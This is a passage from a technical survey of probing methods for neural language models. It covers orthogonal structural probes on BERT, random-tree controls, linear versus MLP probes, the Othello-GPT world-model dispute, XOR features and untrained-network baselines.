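They scored each probe by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each task they reported the best layer's score, averaged over six runs. They scored real structures on held-out sentences but random trees on the training sentences. A random tree for one sentence doesn't help predict the tree for another, so the random-tree score measures only how closely the probe fitted arbitrary trees in training. In the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, by contrast, a word keeps its random label in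 every sentence, so memorising it helps on new text.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) follows the original design more closely in a task about pairs of words. It gives each pair of word types a fixed random label, which a probe can reuse when the same pair appears in a new sentence. These labels don't form a tree, so they would not suit a probe that outputs tree distances.

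| Task | Ordinary probe | Orthogonal, one task | Orthogonal, all tasks jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Dependency distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.832 |
| WordNet depth | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| WordNet distance | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.792 |
| Position depth | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Position distance | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Random depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.107 |
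| Random distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| Average of real tasks | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Selectivity | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

The constraint barely affected accuracy on dependency trees. The orthogonal probe recovered 82.47% of the links between words, compared with 82.29% for the ordinary probe. The largest losses were on the two WordNet tasks. When all eight tasks were trained jointly, the share of dependency links recovered fell to 79.03%.

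### Most of the gain comes from one task

Selectivity is the average score on the six real tasks minus the average on the two random ones. The orthogonal constraint raised it by 0.040. The score on random depth fell by 0.070 and the score on random distance by 0.022. Because the two are averaged, these falls added 0.035 and 0.011 to selectivity. The average on the real tasks fell by 0.005, so the net gain is 0.041, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The fall in random depth accounts for about 85% of the gain, and without it selectivity would have risen by only 0.006.

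Random depth also accounts for most of the further rise in selectivity to 0.726 under joint training. But sharing a rotation among more tasks does not reliably reduce memorisation. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the four depth tasks together and the four distance tasks together, random depth rose to 0.163 and selectivity fell to 0.699, below its value for separate orthogonal probes.

Random distance may have changed so little because much of its score does not come from memorisation. When the researchers trained only a scaling vector on BERT's original axes, random depth scored 0.008, but random distance scored 0.149. They suggest that probes learn basic properties of trees. For example, if X and Y are one link apart, and so are Y and Z, then X and Z must be two links apart. But this helps only a probe that can already predict some of the distances.

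The scoring may provide a simpler explanation. In a sentence of n words, each word has n distances, including a distance of zero to itself, which is the smallest in both the prediction and the tree. If the score counts that zero and the other distances are in random order, the expected correlation is 3/(n + 1). Limisiewicz and Mareček averaged over sentence lengths from 5 to 50, which would give 0.146, close to the observed 0.149. They don't state whether they counted these zeros. If they did, the memorised part of random distance fell by a quarter, from about 0.09 to 0.07, while random depth fell by a third.

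### Why memorisation fell

Since the constraint rules out no distances for a single task, the difference must come from training. One candidate is the path that gradient descent takes. The orthogonal probe predicts a word's depth as

Σₖ sₖ²(vₖ·h)²

where vₖ is the k-th axis and sₖ its scaling factor. The derivative with respect to sₖ is 2sₖ(vₖ·h)², which is proportional to sₖ itself. An axis whose factor comes close to zero therefore gets almost no signal to grow again. For dependency distance in joint training, most factors ended between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, far too small to recover. The ordinary probe ignores a direction completely only if every row of its matrix B is perpendicular to that direction, which training is less likely to achieve exactly.

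If axes disappear in this way, the probe has fewer free parameters with which to memorise. The orthogonal probe kept 259 axes for random depth and 399 for random distance. A probe with r axes has 1,024r − r(r − 1)/2 free parameters, which gives 231,805 for depth and 329,175 for distance, compared with 524,800 for a probe that keeps every axis. The probe with fewer axes also lost more of its score, as one would expect if rank mattered. But two cases are weak evidence, and Limisiewicz and Mareček do not report the rank of their ordinary probes, which may also have been well below 1,024.

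Their experiments with an L1 penalty on the scaling factors are better evidence that rank matters. The weakest penalty they tried reduced random depth from 0.128 to 0.037, leaving 6 axes, while dependency depth fell only from 0.858 to 0.856, leaving 26. Averaging their figures as before gives a selectivity of about 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the same probes without the penalty. This gain is at least as large as the one from the orthogonal constraint, and most of it again comes from random depth. Limiting the number of axes can therefore reduce memorisation with little effect on dependency depth, but this does not prove that having fewer axes caused the original drop.

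Early stopping is the other candidate. The researchers divided the learning rate by 10 whenever an epoch (one pass through the training data) failed to lower the loss on validation sentences, and stopped after three such cuts in a row brought no improvement. On real trees, this rule lets a probe keep training while it is learning something general. On random trees, a probe can learn little that applies to the validation sentences beyond the typical depth or distance. Further memorisation tends to raise the validation loss, so training soon stops.

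The random-tree score may therefore measure how much a probe memorises before training stops, rather than how much it could memorise. A rough count supports this for depth. Even at 20 words per sentence, the training set would contain about 250,000 random depths, fewer than half the number of parameters in the ordinary probe. The probe cannot predict negative depths, which rules out some fits, but a correlation of 0.206 is still very low for a probe with that many parameters. For distance, the training set would contain about 2.4 million pairs of words, more than any probe of this size could fit.

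Early stopping alone would not favour either probe if both followed the same rule. It would affect the comparison if the orthogonal probe memorised more slowly, for instance because its axes have to stay perpendicular as they turn. Both probes might then reach similar scores with enough training. Training them on random trees without early stopping would test this, but Limisiewicz and Mareček report no such run, and their experiments do not separate any of these causes.

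They did not try a low-rank penalty on the ordinary probe either, rejecting it because the axes of separately trained probes don't correspond. That is a good reason to prefer the orthogonal probe for studying subspaces, but it doesn't address memorisation. The comparison would be easy to run, since Hewitt and Manning had already limited the rank of B, and White and colleagues had penalised the diagonal of BᵀB. If an ordinary probe with 259 axes also scored about 0.136 on random depth, the lower rank would be enough to explain the drop.

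### What the rotation finds

The rotation also shows where a representation stores each structure. After training, the researchers discarded every axis with a scaling factor below 10⁻⁴, which left the correlations practically unchanged. The next table shows how many axes remained for each real task in the single-task probes, and how the correlation changed when the researchers removed a random half of those axes or trained with the strongest L1 penalty.

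| Task | Axes kept | Correlation | Half removed | Axes with strongest penalty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 137 | 0.858 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.822 |
| Dependency distance | 189 | 0.842 | 0.741 | 14 | 0.746 |
| WordNet depth | 19 | 0.884 | 0.784 | 10 | 0.836 |
| WordNet distance | 263 | 0.805 | 0.722 | 52 | 0.737 |
| Position depth | 20 | 0.983 | 0.526 | 3 | 0.981 |
| Position distance | 98 | 0.979 | 0.627 | 11 | 0.970 |

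Limisiewicz and Mareček call information "focal" if a few axes hold most of it. Position depth is the clearest case, because the probe does nearly as well with three well-chosen axes as with twenty, but much worse when a random half of the twenty is removed. Information about WordNet distance is at the other extreme, spread over many axes of similar importance.

The two counts for dependency depth show that the number of axes kept depends on the probe's training as well as on BERT. The count is therefore better read as the number of axes useful to the probe under this training procedure than as the number of dimensions BERT uses for syntax.

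*AST-Probe* (2022) used a different probe to recover the syntax trees of computer programs from five pre-trained models. It also found that a small number of dimensions held the trees, mostly in the middle layers.

Jointly trained probes for dependency distance and WordNet distance shared no axes at layer 16. To judge how surprising this is, we can compare it with the overlap expected if each task's axes were chosen independently at random. If one task keeps a of the 1,024 axes and the other keeps b, the expected overlap is ab/1,024.

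| Layer | Dependency distance | WordNet distance | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 551 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 81 | 346 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 126 | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 463 | 173 | 82 | 78 |

The separation at layers 6 and 16 is far greater than chance would produce. In the top layer, the overlap is about the level expected by chance, so the probes show neither separation nor a special connection.

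Besides their caveat about annotation schemes, Limisiewicz and Mareček allow that syntax and word meaning may be correlated in BERT. They conclude only that BERT encodes the shapes of these two structures separately. The two tasks also cover different pairs of words, which is another reason for caution. Dependency distance applies to every pair in a sentence, but the WordNet task uses only pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs.

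At layer 16, dependency distance shared 23 axes with position distance, well above the 9 or so expected by chance. The researchers say this is because one can often infer dependency links from word order. A probe might exploit this by treating nearby words as linked. Random trees that are unrelated to word order cannot reveal this shortcut, because it would raise the score on real trees without changing the score on random ones. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* raises a similar concern, that averages over natural text do not show whether structural probes find abstract syntax or rely on cues such as the distance between words. One way to look for such shortcuts is to score each grammatical relation separately, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) does.

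Random distance shared even more axes with position: 50 of the 70 that position distance used, compared with 18 expected by chance. To memorise a tree, a probe has to tell the words of a sentence apart, and their positions may be a convenient way to do that.

### Nine languages

*Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, also by Limisiewicz and Mareček, applied the method to multilingual BERT. It used 4,000 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Basque, and compared three settings. In the first, each language had its own rotation and scaling vectors. In the second, the languages shared only the scaling vectors, and in the third they shared the rotation too.

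When each language had its own rotation and scaling vectors, the average correlation for dependency distance was 0.828. Sharing only the scaling vectors left it unchanged, and sharing the rotation too lowered it by 0.015. The loss from a shared rotation was zero for English and Finnish but 0.039 for Chinese and 0.032 for Basque. The largest loss was for WordNet depth in Arabic, where the correlation fell by 0.305 with a shared rotation but only by 0.024 when Arabic had its own. Languages with grammars more like English tended to lose less, and this similarity predicted the loss better than the size of each language's Wikipedia, a proxy for the amount of training text.

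The researchers infer that a rotation can map one language's representations onto another's, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The shared scaling vectors fix only the weights, while the probe learns the directions separately for each language from labelled trees. Two languages could therefore share those weights even if the rest of their representations had little in common.

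Their parsing results show how much the rotation depends on labels. They trained probes on eight languages and tested them on the ninth, measuring the percentage of words assigned the correct parent. These are the results for Chinese:

| Chinese training sentences | Own rotation | Shared rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.44 | 52.92 |
| 100 | 50.27 | 53.71 |
| 1,000 | 60.57 | 57.17 |

Without Chinese sentences to train on, the probe cannot learn a Chinese rotation and does poorly. The researchers estimate that learning a useful rotation takes between 100 and 1,000 sentences. A rotation preserves all distances, but choosing the right one is still a substantial part of what the probe learns.

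This study also found a separation between syntax and word meaning. At layer 7, dependency distance kept 142 of 768 axes and WordNet distance kept 58. They shared no axes, although about 11 shared axes would be expected by chance. The study did not include random trees, so it does not show whether the orthogonal constraint reduces memorisation in other languages.

### Newer language models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the random-tree experiment on a current language model. A repeat would be worth doing because wider models give a probe much more capacity to memorise. With 4,096 activations, a structural probe has about 8.4 million free numbers, 16 times as many as on BERT large. The scores on real trees may also differ. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, thirteen ordinary structural probes on newer models reached peak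 correlations of 0.65 to 0.76 with dependency distance on the same treebank, compared with 0.84 for BERT large.

In the closest work, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained orthogonal and ordinary structural probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They limited the ordinary probe to 256 rows and gave the orthogonal one as many axes as the model had activations, so the probes differed in rank as well as in the orthogonal constraint. The two probes' scores for recovering trees correlated well across models.

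For their control, they trained a probe on pairs of words with the same part of speech to predict the distance between the words' GloVe vectors, which represent words without context. This was meant to check whether the general quality of a model's representations could explain any link between the model's probe scores and its grammatical ability, so it did not measure memorisation either.

Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across the 32 models, the orthogonal probe's scores explained only about 3.5% of the variation in overall BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The scores did predict accuracy on one of the thirteen grammatical phenomena, agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns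 they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this result reflects syntax, because the GloVe control also predicted accuracy on a grammatical task involving irregular word forms.

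## Linear and non-linear probes on the same representation

A common experiment trains a linear and a non-linear probe on the same vectors, using the real labels. If the non-linear probe scores clearly higher, the usual explanation is either that the model encodes the property in a non-linear form that only the stronger probe can read, or that the stronger probe computed the property from other information in the vectors. For example, when predicting dependency edges from ELMo's vectors, an MLP beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task but by 10.6 on the random control task, which shows how much a probe can learn by itself. The second explanation was therefore at least possible.

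The two probes may also differ in how well they train, in which case the gap says little about the model.

### A property the model never computed

Suppose a model's vector for a sentence includes two activations. The first, a, is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The second, b, is 1 if the sentence is a question and 0 otherwise. A researcher probes for the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model does not compute this property anywhere.

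A small MLP can still recover it, as with the two matching activations discussed earlier. With two hidden units and g as the ReLU function, it can output

g(a + b) − 2g(a + b − 1)

The output is 1 when a + b is 1, and 0 when a + b is 0 or 2, which is the XOR of a and b. The best weighted sum gets only three of the four combinations right, or 75% accuracy if all four are equally common. Training with cross-entropy would not find it, because the loss is lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives every sentence a probability of 50%.

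The MLP therefore predicts the XOR of a and b perfectly and the linear probe is useless, although the vectors contain only a and b. A model with 100 such features has 4,950 feature pairs, and an MLP could learn the XOR of any pair.

Limiting the MLP's capacity does not prevent this. A probe with two hidden units could memorise only a few random tags, so it would look highly selective on a control task, but two units are enough to compute an XOR.

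The vectors alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Suppose two models have identical vectors at this layer, but the next layer of the first model combines a and b and uses the result to choose a word, while the second model never combines them. Any probe trained on this layer would score the same on both models, yet many researchers would say that only the first encodes the XOR, which is a claim about the later layers. A gap between the probes shows only that the property is not available in linear form, so choosing between the explanations requires other evidence.

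### Kernel probes in six languages

White and colleagues designed their kernel probes to test for non-linearly encoded syntax without adding weights. They trained the probes on the final layer of multilingual BERT, using at most 12,000 sentences per language. The table gives the percentage of dependency links each probe recovered and the rank correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones.

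| Language | Links: linear | RBF | Polynomial | Correlation: linear | RBF | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 60.99 | 50.10 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.575 |
| English | 57.96 | 62.77 | 59.67 | 0.738 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 63.08 | 57.12 | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 71.87 | 67.58 | 0.703 | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 56.96 | 54.43 | 0.512 | 0.538 | 0.578 |
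| Turkish | 58.87 | 61.67 | 55.29 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.642 |

The RBF kernel recovered more links than the linear probe in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 points, and every gain was statistically significant, but it gave the best correlation only in Basque and Turkish. White and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's focus on nearby words. The polynomial kernel beat the linear probe on both scores in English and Tamil and did worse in the other four languages. The sigmoid kernel was worse than the linear probe in every language.

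White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. The gain in links does not support this because, as noted earlier, a linear probe with the same matrix B would produce the same trees. Linear probes that match the RBF scores and beat the polynomial kernel therefore exist in all six languages, but training did not find them.

One possible reason is that the linear probe lacks the RBF kernel's focus on nearby words. The paper's abstract also credits the improvement to the kernel "in conjunction with regularization", so some of it may come from the regularization penalty if the linear probe had none. The loss may also matter, because the printed formula compares tree distances with unsquared distances between vectors, and Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better. If the code follows that formula, the linear baseline was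 weaker than it needed to be.

The remaining evidence for non-linear encoding is that the polynomial kernel had a higher correlation than both the linear and RBF probes in English and Tamil. This kernel can express distances that no linear probe can, so its capacity is a concern, and a control for it would have been useful.

White and colleagues left out selectivity because existing control tasks don't apply to whole trees, but a sentence-level control is possible. Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees are one version, though they measure only how well a probe fits its training sentences. Another version would assign each word type a random point in space and link the words of each sentence by the minimum spanning tree of their points. These trees would have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe that had memorised the points could predict the trees for new sentences.

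Such a control would have shown whether the polynomial kernel's gains in English and Tamil were larger on real trees than on arbitrary ones. For the RBF kernel, it could show whether the improved training also helps with arbitrary trees. It could not show that BERT encodes syntax non-linearly, since a linear probe can produce the same trees. Even for the polynomial kernel, larger gains on real trees would not rule out that the kernel had combined two linearly encoded features, as in the XOR example.

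Pal and Pawar, who redesigned the probe after failing to reproduce the original, found smaller gains. On the last layer of the standard English BERT, their RBF probe recovered 69.71% of links and their linear probe 66.65%. On BERT large, the figures were 60.77% and 60.10%. They report no significance tests, and the 0.67-point difference on BERT large could easily be noise.

They also compared the predicted trees by eye, using a measure of how strongly a probe connects two words, and found that the RBF probe made fewer but stronger connections. They calculated strength by dividing the predicted distance by the true distance. For two directly linked words, the true distance is 1, so a higher strength means that the probe placed them further apart. The visual comparison is therefore hard to interpret, and the main evidence for the RBF probe is its three-point gain on the smaller model.

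### Othello-GPT and the missing board

The best-known dispute about linear and non-linear probes concerns Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8×8 grid. Each move flips any lines of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue a list of Othello moves with a legal one. It had eight layers with 512 activations each, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games by human players, with a fifth held out. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. It still did well on the full test set when the researchers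 removed from its training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table shows each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
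|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| MLP | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, while the MLP was almost perfect on the network trained on random games. On the untrained network, the MLP beat the linear probe by only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues concluded that training had given the model a representation of the board, but not in a simple linear form. This was a careful argument by the usual standards of probing, because the result on the untrained network showed that the MLP could not recover the board from just any encoding of the moves.

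Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained model but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. Black discs were "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered moves, and white discs were the reverse. At its best layer, a linear probe for these labels was 99.6% accurate. For black and white labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best MLP probe 98.7%.

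*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) made the same change of labels and reported that the linear probe succeeded even on an Othello-GPT with only one layer.

### Why the colours looked non-linear

The relation between colour, ownership and turn explains the results. For a given disc, let m be 1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on odd-numbered moves and −1 on even-numbered ones. Then m × t is 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn, written with 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. If the model stores m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can read either one but not their product, which an MLP can compute.

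The linear probes' scores fit this account. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified all of them but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the other 47%, an error of about 23.5%. The linear probes' errors on the network trained on random games were between 20.4% and 23.1%, so they had apparently learned which squares were occupied but little about colour. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, so it is the easy part of the task.

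Both explanations of the gap were therefore partly right. The model tracked the board and did most of the computation by keeping track of the flips. But the MLP probe most likely did the last step itself, combining ownership with turn to get colour.

The test on an untrained network could not show whether the MLP was computing colour from ownership, because an untrained network does not represent ownership in a form the probe can use. The MLP's poor score there showed that it could not do the whole task, but it might still have done part of it on the trained network. Any control that removes the information a probe would combine has the same weakness.

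A more revealing check would be to train one linear probe on only odd-numbered moves and another on only even-numbered moves. Within each set, t is constant, so colour and ownership are the same label up to a swap of names, and both probes should reach the accuracy of the "mine" and "yours" probe. More generally, if an MLP outperforms a linear probe by combining a property with a second feature, holding that feature constant should close the gap in accuracy. This check requires the researcher to guess the second feature. An MLP can learn to use the feature without the researcher identifying it, which is one practical reason to train one even if a linear probe is the preferred measure.

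The untrained baseline in Nanda and colleagues' table looks faulty. The table lists the linear probe's accuracy on a randomly initialised network as 34% to 37%, but a probe could reach about 53% by always answering "empty", and Li and colleagues' linear probes were over 70% accurate on such a network for black and white. The probe's 99.6% accuracy on the trained network therefore has no sound baseline. A proper baseline is unlikely to come close to 99.6%, but it might narrow the difference considerably.

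The model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, may explain why ownership is the natural variable for it. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. These heads could provide a first estimate that each disc belongs to the player who placed it, which is wrong only for discs that have changed hands. This may be why linear probes already do well in a one-layer model, which has little room to replay a game. Later layers would then correct the estimate for flips. In support of this, a linear probe for which discs the latest move had flipped scored 74.8 in the first layer tested and 97.1 in the sixth on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100.

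Another reason is that a move is legal if it encloses the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are. A model that stores ownership can therefore apply one rule on every turn, while a model that stores colour would need one rule for black and another for white.

### What changing the board showed

Both groups also tested whether the model uses the board it represents. They altered the activations so that a probe would classify one square differently, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in many small steps, following the gradient of the MLP probe. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer.

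Editing the activations to flip a disc left an average of 0.12 errors per board with the MLP method and 0.10 with the linear method, compared with 2.72 without an edit. For removing a disc, the averages were 0.11, 0.02 and 2.73. An error is either an illegal move among the model's top predictions or a legal move missing from them.

The MLP method can succeed even if colour is not a variable in the model. Each edit applies to one position in one game, where it is a particular player's turn, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Following the MLP's gradient probably moved the activations roughly along the ownership direction, with the sign depending on whose turn it was. Li and colleagues' successful edits therefore could not confirm that the board was encoded non-linearly, because intervening through a non-linear probe can work even when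 the model encodes the variable linearly. The linear method has the advantage of identifying which direction to change, and that direction is the same in every game.

### Linear in which labels?

Nanda and colleagues conclude that a probe can mislead researchers who project their own concepts onto a model. People watching a game see black and white discs, so those were the obvious labels. The representation looked non-linear with those labels and linear with another pair of labels for the same discs, although the vectors had not changed. The claim that a model "represents the board linearly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the labels, just as a claim about usable information is incomplete unless it specifies the family of probes.

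They illustrate this with gravity. The force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. If a neuron stored the squared distance, we could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second might be more natural for a model that calculates forces. Structural probes involve a similar choice between plain and squared distances.

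A researcher who tries many ways of coding a property may eventually find one that a linear probe predicts well by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the Othello result, because there were few plausible codings, the probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, and edits along the new directions changed the model's moves as expected. A vaguer property, such as whether a text is honest, can be labelled in many more ways, so a small improvement from recoding it would be much weaker evidence.

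### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties cannot be represented along a single direction, however one labels them. In some language models, the days of the week lie in calendar order on a circle in activation space, and so do the months. Researchers have moved a model's hidden state around the circle and changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

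A circle takes up two dimensions, but this does not make it invisible to a linear probe. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around it. A linear classifier can give each day a weight vector that points at that day's position, and then the correct day always gets the highest score. Whether a linear probe can read the circle again depends on the labels:

- If the task is to name the day, a linear classifier can be perfect.
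- If the task is to tell weekends from weekdays, it can also be perfect, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line can cut them off from the rest.
- If the task is to pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, no straight line can do it, because other days lie between them.
- If the task is to predict the day's number from 1 to 7 by linear regression, the best fit explains only 66% of the variation, because Sunday (7) is next to Monday (1).

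An MLP could do all four tasks, so it would beat the linear probe on the last two and tie with it on the first two. Researchers can find the circle by looking at how the vectors are arranged, but not by comparing the probes' accuracies.

A network can also store two features at different scales along the same direction. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let one activation equal 10a + b, so that it can be −11, −9, 9 or 11. A linear probe can read a from the sign, but b alternates between −1 and 1 as the activation increases, so no single threshold separates its two values. An MLP can read b by first computing a and then subtracting 10a. Researchers have found layered codes of this general kind in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Later steps in such a network depend on the non-linear code, so an MLP's advantage would reflect how the network stores its information rather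 than a combination that only the probe computes.

### Linear probes that read XORs

As the XOR example assumed, a linear probe cannot read the XOR of two features unless the model has computed it, but trained language models seem to compute many XORs for which they have no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an Alignment Forum post, describes experiments on LLaMA-2-13B. In one, half of the statements about cities began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. In another, each text ended with "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and a linear probe could read the XOR of "true" and "banana".

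It is hard to see why a model would need to know the second of these. One commenter proposed that it arises from interference: a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Let a and b be 1 or 0, and let the model add a vector v when a is 1 and a vector w when b is 1. If the vector for a shifts by a small amount d when b is also present, the representation is

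h = av + bw + abd

The XOR of a and b equals a + b − 2ab. If d points even slightly outside the plane of v and w, a linear probe can read a, b and ab separately and add them with weights of 1, 1 and −2. The shift can be tiny, since an unregularised linear probe can make up for a small signal with large weights.

The evidence fits this account reasonably well. The features for "Alice" and "not" accounted for some of the largest variation in the vectors, while their XOR appeared only in directions with much less variation. After the model's weights were shuffled, a linear probe could still read "Alice" and "not", but on their XOR it did no better than the 75% accuracy possible without an XOR direction. So the XOR comes from something the model learned, though not necessarily from a useful computation. Others in the discussion suggested that some XORs are useful, since "not" reverses the meaning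 of what it applies to, or that a model computes many combinations early on because it does not yet have the information to select the ones it will need. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

If XORs are often linearly readable, then the absence of a gap between linear and non-linear probes is also weaker evidence about what the model computes. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe succeeds on combinations that the model may have produced only by accident. A linear probe's success is therefore not enough to show that the model computed the property and stored it for later use, though researchers often infer this.

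The effect does not occur in Othello-GPT, where colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. An MLP can recover colour from the model's vectors, so the model must represent both ownership and turn, but linear probes could not read colour. Researchers therefore have to test each model to find out whether a linear probe can read a particular combination.

### Recent comparisons on language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that trained both linear and non-linear probes mostly found small gaps between them or none, and the choice of probe did not change their conclusions. The reasons differ by study, and few of these comparisons were hard tests.

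In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed LLaMA-3.2-3B for spatial relations in sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They used 61 objects and six relations, and held some objects out for testing. The linear probe was 100% accurate at layers 8, 16 and 24. The MLP was also 100% accurate at layers 8 and 16, but fell to 97% at layer 24. They infer that the model encodes the relations linearly.

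The inference is correct in the narrow sense that a linear probe can read the spatial relations. But each sentence states its relation with a word such as "above" or "behind", and the probe only has to tell which of six expressions appeared. Both probes score at or near the maximum, so the comparison cannot show whether the model has a linear map of space or has only carried the identity of a word to the end of the sentence. Tehenan and colleagues argue that the simplicity of linear probes reduces the risk of overfitting, but the main worry is that the answer is in the prompt.

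The MLP's slight disadvantage in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, described earlier, is due more to training on small datasets than to how the models encode bias. With more data, non-linear probes might outperform linear ones.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reduced the probe's dependence on labels. It trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves, and reports accuracies of up to 99% at matching the models' moves to board positions without training on labelled pairs. A method given no correct answers has much less opportunity to learn the task, so the result usefully supports the earlier findings. It bears more directly on whether the models represent the board's layout than on whether they represent who owns each disc.

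Yang and colleagues probed for the direction a viewer faces after several turns, a task closer to the XOR example. They do not report how much higher their MLP probes scored than their linear ones. With the MLP probes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did better than LLaMA2-7B, and the trend across its layers stayed the same.

The MLP's higher score, however, may mean either that the models encode direction in a form that a linear probe partly misses, or that the MLP computes the last turn itself. The direction after a turn depends on the direction before it and the angle of the turn, which the prompt states. If a vector contains both, an MLP can add them. For example, when the viewer faces north or south and turns by 0 or 180 degrees, the new direction is the XOR of the old direction and the turn. One could test this by training a separate linear probe for each angle and direction of the final turn,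 as with the odd and even moves in Othello, to see whether they match the MLP's score.

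## Comparing representations: untrained networks, word vectors and complexity scores

Researchers can also keep the probe fixed and change the vectors it reads. They usually compare the trained network with one that has the same architecture but random weights. The probe's performance on the random network must come from the probe, the architecture or the input, not from the network having been trained.

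The difference between the trained and untrained scores estimates what training added, but it can be too low. A probe may have to memorise words on the untrained network but find a better cue on the trained one, in which case subtracting the untrained score takes away too much.

### Less data for the probe, a wider gap

Zhang and Bowman made this comparison with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained some as language models and others to translate, to reproduce the input sentence (autoencoders) or to predict neighbouring sentences. They then trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units on each of these networks and on two with random weights. The probing tasks were part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 labels for how it combines with the words around it.

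The table shows probe accuracy on the better layer of an untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup rule gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Probe's training data | Tags: untrained | Trained | Lookup | Supertags: untrained | Trained | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
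| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe learns from all the data, training the network seems to add only 3.1 points to tagging accuracy. With 1% of the data, or about 400 sentences, the gap between the trained and untrained networks is 20.3 points, and the untrained network does worse than the lookup rule. This fits Zhang and Bowman's suspicion that probes memorise configurations of words, which takes many examples.

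The untrained network's layers support this explanation. With all the training data, its first recurrent layer scored about 3.6 points higher than its random word vectors, so the probe gained from the neighbouring words. With 1% of the data, the recurrent layer scored almost five points lower than the word vectors. The neighbours apparently made the current word harder to recognise, and the probe had too few examples to learn what they implied.

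Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. The untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained language models gave better tags despite preserving less information about nearby words, so memorised configurations are unlikely to explain their advantage.

The amount of probe data can reverse a ranking. Probes trained on all the data tagged words better from the untrained networks than from any autoencoder, but probes trained on 1% of it did better on the autoencoders.

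### Why random weights do not give a score of zero

A random network scores well because it keeps different words apart. Suppose a layer multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix W with m rows, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For two words x and y, each coordinate of W(x − y) has an expected square of ‖x − y‖²/m. Adding up the m coordinates gives

E‖Wx − Wy‖² = ‖x − y‖²

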